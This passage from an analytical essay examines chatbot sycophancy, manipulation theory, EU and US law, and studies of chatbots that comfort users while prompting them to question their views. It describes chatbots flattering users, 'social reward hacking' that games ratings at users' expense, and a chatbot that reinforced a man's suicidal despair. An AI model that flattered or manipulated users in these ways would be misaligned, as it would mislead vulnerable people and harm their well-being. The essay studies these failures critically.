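| Carelessness | It aims at an effect and disregards the person's reasons | Probably, if the developer cared only about approval |

Even if the chatbot manipulated Ruth, she may not have lost any autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) imagine an app called Breakthrough that prompts its users to question their goals and break free of social convention. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses the change completely. Klenk and Hancock consider her autonomous but think the app has manipulated her, because its influence on her life is so overpowering. They conclude that researchers need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy and can't infer this from manipulation alone.

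The example doesn't settle the question, because Susser and colleagues could reply that the app hides nothing and so hasn't manipulated Cordula. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, particularly since experiments on chatbots that agree with users have measured few of the conditions for autonomy.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulators must intend their influence to be hidden. A chatbot without intentions therefore cannot manipulate anybody, although the company that built it can. They don't think a commercial incentive is enough to make influence manipulative. For example, they don't consider it clearly manipulative for Uber to profit from lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening.

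Much depends on what the developer knows. A company that trains on users' ratings without realizing that the ratings reward agreement has not deliberately hidden anything. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits this description. But a company that discovers the effect, sees that users mistake agreement for an honest opinion, and keeps the chatbot agreeable because users stay longer is relying on their mistake. This is at least close to what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice, a strategy that "a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation". A company that secretly made its chatbot more agreeable whenever a user seemed lonely would have no plausible defence.

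In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, sets a lower bar for intention. He argues that we can attribute a developer's intentions to its chatbot, including indirect ones. He illustrates indirect intention with Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit King William II. On this reasoning, a company that sets out to give people an artificial friend also intends the long hours they will predictably spend with it.

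But intending people to stay is different from intending them to misunderstand why the chatbot agrees with them. Krook's evidence of intention is Replika's app-store listing, which advertised a friend with "no judgment". That gives users some warning that the chatbot won't criticize them. A general-purpose assistant that people consult for answers comes with no such warning, so its agreement may mislead them more.

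Kirk and colleagues describe "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot uses social and emotional cues to win good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. It is a form of reward hacking, where an AI system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because such effects are hard to identify. A developer could then be at fault for failing to look for them, even if it never manipulated anyone.

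### Mirroring and the EU AI Act

Krook is most concerned about mirroring. People like someone who looks sad at a funeral because the sadness seems to show empathy. A chatbot can give the same signal without any concern, and so win trust it doesn't deserve. Since firms profit from the conversations that follow, Krook suggests that chatbots may be inherently manipulative. This is too sweeping, because a chatbot can match Ruth's sadness without telling her anything false about Martin. The undeserved trust matters more when she asks for advice.

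Krook's main example is a Belgian man whose death by suicide the press reported in March 2023. He had been in despair about the climate and spent six weeks talking to a chatbot called Eliza, which reinforced his despair and encouraged him to die. Krook calls this an almost textbook case of AI manipulation. It probably isn't manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, since nobody seems to have intended a hidden influence. Krook observes that a company that wants users' attention has nothing to gain from their deaths. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can do grave harm even when nobody intends to manipulate the user.

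The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Krook doubts the ban would cover cases like the Belgian man's. A court would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from his existing illness and decide whether anyone had acted purposefully. Krook thinks foreseeable harm might be enough, but he relies on a passage from the European Parliament's 2023 draft. The adopted article gives him some support, because it covers techniques with the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, but it still contains the word "purposefully".

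Ruth would have a weaker case, because she would need to show that ending a relationship by mistake was a significant harm and that the chatbot had caused it. Teo and colleagues argue more generally that the Act is poorly suited to companion chatbots, because the harm can build up gradually within a relationship and without clear intent. They also describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during the conversations. Ruth might have been secure when she first opened the app, in which case a law that protected only people who were already vulnerable would not have covered her.

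### Standards for an ongoing relationship

A relationship can be bad for someone without being manipulative or illegal. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, therefore start from the values that make human relationships appropriate. They propose four of these values as minimum requirements for relationships with assistants and let users decide what kind of relationship they want beyond that.

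| Value | What it requires | What it implies for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The burdens don't consistently outweigh the benefits | Comfort that makes someone feel better usually qualifies |
| Flourishing | People have room to become who they want to be | Constant agreement gives them no reason to examine their assumptions |
| Autonomy | People act on their own motives and give valid consent | Users should know how readily the chatbot agrees |
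| Care | The more powerful party takes responsibility for the other's needs | Developers should not encourage reliance and then abruptly withdraw support |

Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that comparing chatbots to good friends has limits. Some people choose a chatbot because it isn't human, and they may not want it to behave like a good friend.

Kirk and colleagues define **socioaffective alignment** as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. They identify three conflicts within a user's interests: between immediate comfort and long-term growth, between accepting influence and making one's own choices, and between companionship with an AI and relationships with people.

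The two standards can lead to different conclusions about Ruth. If she says after a month that she wants only support, Manzini and colleagues' standard seems to favour giving it to her, because it reserves growth for those who wish it. Kirk and colleagues would also ask whether the month had led her to want only support. That question is important, but they offer no rule for deciding when the answer should override what she says.

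Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that it is wrong, other things being equal, to encourage people to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner when an outside company can rewrite it at will. Someone flattered by a friend can confront the friend, who has to answer for it, but when a chatbot flatters a user, the company that controls its behaviour is not part of the conversation.

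Even when a company improves a chatbot by withdrawing a flattering update, as OpenAI did, users who had come to rely on its support could suddenly find it colder through no choice of their own. Developers who reduce sycophancy therefore have a reason to warn users and to keep the chatbot comforting.

### Comfort or judgment?

When Ruth writes "I just need to get this out", she is asking for comfort, and the chatbot can give it without saying anything about Martin's motives. But she is asking for a judgment when she writes "Was I wrong to leave him?" Automatically telling her she was right would be like a surveyor telling every buyer that the house is sound. Most buyers hope to hear that, but they hired the surveyor to find out whether it is true. Objecting to this isn't paternalistic, because the surveyor has failed the buyers by their own standards.

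Some requests are harder to classify. When Ruth says "Tell me I did the right thing," she is asking for endorsement, but she may want it the way a nervous student wants a friend to say she will pass. If she knows the chatbot would say it to anyone, nobody has deceived her, though she may still come to believe it. "Am I overreacting?" could be either kind of request, and the chatbot may have to ask which she means.

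The chatbot's role can also affect what people expect of it. An essay in Stuff describes a chatbot that insists on changing the subject when someone says he feels depressed. This would be wrong for a friend but might be reasonable for a tutor. But a general-purpose assistant has no single role. Manzini and colleagues point out that someone may confide in the same assistant that is teaching him to code.

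### What disclosure and consent could settle

If users know how a chatbot chooses its replies, its influence is no longer hidden. Telling them only that it is an AI, as the EU AI Act requires, leaves that influence hidden. Ruth already knows she is talking to a machine. Krook adds that such labels can backfire. He cites a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI, but notes that other studies have found the opposite.

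A useful disclosure would show her how much weight to give the chatbot's agreement. Suppose tests showed that it agreed with 90% of users who were in the right and 80% of those who were in the wrong. If she started out 50% sure that she was right, its agreement should make her only about 53% sure, because it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Disagreement would be much more informative and should reduce her confidence to about 33%. A notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes" wouldn't give her this information. Developers can't easily measure such rates for real quarrels, but they could for invented ones in which the facts are known.

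Users may also be mistaken about why a chatbot agrees with them. Shevlin's *All too human?* distinguishes people who treat a chatbot's feelings as make-believe from those who sincerely believe in them. Sincere believers are more likely to mistake its agreement for a loyal friend's. Shevlin suspects that many companion users are sincere, partly because some were devastated when Replika changed. But people also grieve for fictional characters, so the users' distress is weak evidence of what they believe.

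Manzini and colleagues adopt criteria from medical ethics under which consent is valid only if it is informed, voluntary, and given by someone capable of consenting. A child or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not be capable of consenting, and someone who has become emotionally dependent on the chatbot may not be consenting voluntarily.

Agreeing to terms of service is not enough either, because people often don't read them and can't foresee everything they will use the chatbot for. Ruth might have signed up for help with her spreadsheets. The company could ask her again after a few months, but by then the chatbot may have influenced her answer. The company could instead ask new users how much disagreement they want and later show them their original answers beside their current settings, so they could decide whether they liked the change.

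## Can a chatbot comfort people and still help them question their views?

A chatbot can do both, at least in a short exchange. In a 2026 experiment, people believed a painful thought least after a reply that first comforted them and then asked about the evidence. Getting chatbots to do this routinely is harder, because users rate such replies almost the same as others, models have done poorly at dropping flattery once they have started, and most laws on companion chatbots deal with other dangers.

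### Comfort first, then questions

In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) asked 389 Chinese-speaking adults, most of them students, to imagine one of four setbacks. In one, somebody takes longer than expected to answer a message, and the painful thought is that this person may not care. Participants rated how believable the thought was and how bad they felt, both before and after reading a reply. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of reply, which DeepSeek had drafted and they had edited. The examples in the table are illustrative.

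| Reply | What it might sound like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | "People answer messages at different speeds." | Belief in the thought ended up highest |
| Comfort | "Waiting is hard, and it makes sense that you're hurt." | Lower belief, and more relief than questions gave |
| Questions | "What do you know for certain, and what are you guessing?" | Lower belief still, and better alternative thoughts than after comfort |
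| Comfort, then questions | Both, in that order | Lowest belief |

Participants found the thought less believable after comfort alone than after neutral information. Carl Rogers would have expected this result, though critics of validating chatbots would expect the opposite. But none of the replies endorsed the thought, and participants only imagined the setback and read a single fixed text. The researchers had also chosen thoughts that went beyond the evidence, so they could count any drop in belief as progress. The same measure would have given equal credit to a reply that talked someone out of a correct suspicion.

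Some clinicians also recommend supporting people before challenging them. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), some experts defended agreeing with a client as a way to support them, and several wanted challenge to follow later. They disagreed about when to challenge, because the same response could help one client and harm another.

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* describes a research chatbot for people with relationship problems. The researchers told it to reflect what the client said, validate it, ask one question at a time, and save its suggestions for the end of a conversation of at least 20 exchanges. Someone who logs off after five exchanges would therefore get the validation without the suggestions.

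A chatbot can also let users reinterpret a stressful event themselves. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) took 100 employees of a technology company through 11 questions about something stressful. The first seven covered the situation and the person's thoughts, feelings and actions. The last four asked whether the event justified such a strong reaction and how else to see it. GPT-4o acknowledged each answer and asked for missing details, but was instructed not to offer a new interpretation.

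Participants' stress about the situation fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Many felt validated, and some described seeing the problem differently. The study had no control group, so people might have calmed down just as much by writing about the problem or waiting 15 minutes.

### A lesson in intellectual humility

Mahjabin and Baten tried to make people more willing to revise their beliefs in general. They randomly assigned 400 American adults to one of two 12-minute conversations with GPT-4.1. The control group talked about healthcare, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs. The other group discussed three parts of intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and changing one's mind when the evidence is strong. That conversation had three stages of four minutes each:

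1. Participants explained the ideas in their own words.
2. They applied the ideas to situations and examined their own answers.
3. They came up with examples of their own and defended them.

This was a Socratic dialogue, in which the chatbot teaches mainly by asking questions. In 20 to 40 words, each reply built on what the person had just said and asked one open question. The researchers also told the model to be friendly and accepting, because people show more humility when they feel understood.

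Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." The average rose by 0.26 points after the humility lesson and 0.07 in the control group. The 0.19-point difference was the same two weeks later, although 54 people had missed at least one survey by then.

Mahjabin and Baten report that the lesson's effect on humility was 0.46 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.41 two weeks later. The 0.46 figure appears to be relative to the spread in how much people changed. That gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the spread in people's humility at the start. After the lesson, 14.5% of those who took it had improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group, so the lesson produced a clear improvement in about one person in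 ten.

Even that may be too generous, because the lesson came close to teaching people the answers to the questionnaire. The chatbot spent 12 minutes presenting openness to evidence as a good thing, and the questionnaire then asked people whether they were open to evidence. Mahjabin and Baten argue that people's wish to look good does not unduly distort such questionnaires, but the evidence for that comes from people who had not first been taught the right answers. The two-week result makes it less likely that people were simply being polite, though they may have remembered what they had learned to say.

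The study also did not test whether anyone revised a specific belief. A user could sincerely agree that her beliefs may be wrong and still be certain that her friend despises her. Because the lesson combined warmth, staged exercises and questions, it is unclear which of them worked.

### Five principles for reflection

Some designers start from autonomy instead of accuracy. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles for AI tools that help people reflect. It derives them from Aristotle and from philosophers of technology and experience. The aim is for users to keep deciding for themselves what their experiences mean.

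Suppose Ruth writes to her chatbot after another silent dinner with Martin, and it replies:

> "I'm so sorry. That must have been lonely. Martin is showing you that you don't matter to him, and you deserve better."

A version that follows the principles might be:

> "I'm so sorry. That must have been lonely. I only know Martin through what you've told me, so I can't tell why he has gone quiet. Would you like to talk about how tonight felt, or about what might explain his silence? You once told me you never judge a colleague without asking what happened. Does that apply here?"

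| Principle | What it asks of the chatbot | What changed in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Let insights come from the user | It asks what might be behind the silence and doesn't tell her |
| Calibrated responsiveness | Give more or less guidance as the user needs it | It offers a choice between comfort and analysis |
| Reflective ambiguity | Leave room for several interpretations | It doesn't settle what Martin's silence means |
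| Transparency of mediation | Show how it reached its output | It admits that it has heard only her side |
| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | Connect the moment to the user's values over time | It reminds her of a standard she set herself |

Both replies offer the same comfort. But if Ruth had described controlling behaviour, the second would be a bad reply because it leaves open what that behaviour means.

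The principles can also conflict. Kim and colleagues warn that a system that reframes someone's experience uninvited may erode their agency, yet they also want systems to encourage critical thinking and not just affirm users. They partly resolve this by having the chatbot make proposals that users can accept, postpone or reject. This works for users willing to consider a proposal, but those who are already certain will reject it.

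To compare the principles with existing products, Kim and colleagues examined six apps that people use for journaling or reflection: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper. Mindsera told users how they felt in percentages, such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". When a user kept mentioning stress, Wysa sent her to a gratitude list, which neither endorses her view of the problem nor helps her examine it. During the conversations, none of the apps explicitly mentioned that it was using AI.

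The researchers also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start the reflection themselves always or most of the time, and 17 valued tools that left room for their own interpretation. Respondents could pick more than one kind of help with life's challenges. Ten chose insightful questions, eight chose encouragement and validation, and five chose soothing words. The sample is too small to represent users in general, and the study did not test whether following the principles changes how anyone thinks.

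None of the principles involves the people who might correct the user. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young Americans to design chatbots for situations such as a quarrel. There, the chatbot's job was to calm the user and help her decide how to respond, rather than take her side. Participants also imagined using a chatbot to sort out their thoughts and rehearse what to say before a difficult disclosure. A chatbot used this way might lead Ruth to talk to Martin, who could tell her why he has gone quiet.

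### Testing for what users miss

Developers can shift a chatbot towards this kind of reply with simple changes, such as giving it a therapist persona, but they need a way to check whether the change worked. Users' ratings are a poor guide because lay readers often miss endorsement. In the study by Chi and colleagues, individual readers also barely agreed on how strongly a reply endorsed the user. Agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

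Trained raters can look for specific behaviours, although they too disagreed fairly often about endorsement. The two language models that scored the replies agreed reasonably well with the trained raters' average (0.63 and 0.65). Chi and colleagues therefore recommend combining ratings from users, trained raters and models. Users can report whether a reply feels helpful, trained raters can establish what it does, and models can apply the same criteria to thousands of replies.

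They also suggest, but have not tested, checking individual replies for strong endorsement and adding a reframing step where appropriate. If 30 in 100 replies endorsed the user's view, a check that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 24 endorsements and 7 harmless replies, and miss 6 endorsements. A larger problem is that some endorsements are warranted, and the checker has no more information about the quarrel than the chatbot does. It could at least check whether a reply goes beyond what the user described, as when "he came home late" becomes "he doesn't value you".

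Researchers can test a chatbot's judgment without knowing all the facts of a quarrel by telling it each person's side in a separate conversation. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had cleared the original writer. GPT-5.4-mini cleared both people in 25% of the conflicts without special instructions, 19% when told to be objective, and 63% when told to be strongly sycophantic. Both people may occasionally be blameless, but a chatbot that routinely clears both is not judging the quarrels on their merits.

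Their tests also show that measuring validation alone can miss differences in sycophancy. The mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of replies, but the strong one accepted the user's framing of the problem more often (72% against 59%).

A chatbot's endorsement of a user's views can also build up over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes tests with simulated users who try to get a chatbot to agree with them. One simulates a person with depressive thoughts who pushes the chatbot to confirm that nothing will improve, but never admits to wanting confirmation. A test that used only direct questions would miss this gradual endorsement.

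Once developers can measure sycophancy, they can train a model to be less sycophantic, but the training may make it too critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents one such training method and reports both how sycophantic a model remains and how over-critical it becomes. The paper notes that lower sycophancy on its measures doesn't establish what the best reply would be.

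### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models, in published rules, for roughly this combination of comfort and honesty. In the constitution it released in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to flatter people or try to maximize their engagement or reliance. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of it. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, a standard close to John Christman's test of autonomy. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

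OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which has a section called "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, models should act as a "firm sounding board" and not change their stance just to agree with the user. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. In the same revision, OpenAI instructed models to acknowledge the feelings of users with delusional beliefs without reinforcing the beliefs. OpenAI wrote this guidance for possible delusions and mania, not for ordinary quarrels.

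In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. For conversations involving possible psychosis or mania, the rate rose from 27% to 92%. Automated graders produced these scores, and the clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

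In December 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models would change course when they continued real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. The test came before the new constitution, and Anthropic has since replaced these models. But it shows that a model can avoid sycophancy in new conversations and still fail to correct it in a long conversation where the user has been hearing agreement.

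### What the law covers

Most laws on companion chatbots require companies to respond to suicidal users, protect minors or disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Few address how chatbots affect adults' beliefs.

| Law | Takes effect | Self-harm, minors or disclosure? | Belief or autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Not directly | Autonomy, if significant harm is likely |
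| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Self-harm and disclosure | No |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | All three | No |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | All three | Yes |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | All three | Partly, for minors |

The EU's ban applies to techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which is close to a definition of damaged autonomy. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban also requires purposeful manipulation and significant harm, so it doesn't cover most everyday endorsement.

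New York requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law is similar and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. Washington goes further by restricting manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, including excessive praise. These laws offer little to an adult whose chatbot agrees with everything she says, beyond a reminder that it is a machine. Stronger disclosure might not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that even explicit warnings about sycophancy did not make people meaningfully less sure that they were in the right.

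China's rules come closest to addressing the concerns about belief and dependence. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that barred providers from using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and from designing chatbots to replace social interaction or control users' psychology. However, the draft also required providers to use training data that reflected "core socialist values". A government that decides when a chatbot has led people to unreasonable beliefs can use the same power to promote its own beliefs.

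Courts may act where these laws do not. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints address belief by alleging that the chatbot encouraged delusions. They also allege that it gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The attorneys general could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about safety, so a court might never decide how much a chatbot should agree with an adult about her marriage.

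### The costs of challenge

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid challenging users, who may leave for a more sycophantic chatbot. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred a sycophantic one. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated the objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the objective chatbot less than the unprompted one (3.73 against 4.26), although it stuck to correct answers far better under pressure.

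However, people did not cut their conversations with the objective chatbot short, averaging 3.57 exchanges per topic with it and 3.38 with the unprompted one. The participants were paid, so these averages are weak evidence of whether they would have come back the next day.

The objective chatbot's low ratings may also be due more to a lack of comfort than to unwelcome challenge. In the benchmark tests, it validated users in 50% of its replies, compared with 78% for the unprompted chatbot. Naveed and Fain did not vary agreement and warmth separately, so they cannot tell which mattered. A chatbot that was just as willing to disagree, but comforted people as often as the unprompted one, might have lost much less approval.

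Some users want their chatbot to challenge them more. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), several people who used chatbots for emotional support called theirs a "yes-man", and many had written instructions telling it to stop flattering them. One wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". The researchers object that a chatbot that challenges people only on request, then goes back to validating them, still validates by default. Relying on requests could also miss the people who most need a second opinion, since they may be the least likely to ask for one.

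Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, compare giving people what they want now to handing a cigarette to someone who wants to quit. The comparison fits a user who has asked in advance for honesty, but not one who only wants sympathy.

A chatbot that helps people reconsider their views also influences what they conclude. Two of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' questions prompt people to see a stressful event as a challenge or an opportunity. That may help an employee who is nervous about a presentation. But an employee whose manager is bullying them may be right to see a threat, and the questions would nudge them towards putting up with the bullying.

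Questions can therefore steer people as effectively as statements, while sounding more polite. A developer could test for this by giving a chatbot the same account of Martin in two sets of conversations, one where Ruth leans towards leaving and one where she leans towards staying. If the chatbot asked about Martin's side in 80% of the first set but raised reasons to leave in only 20% of the second, it would be steering people towards staying, even if every question sounded neutral.
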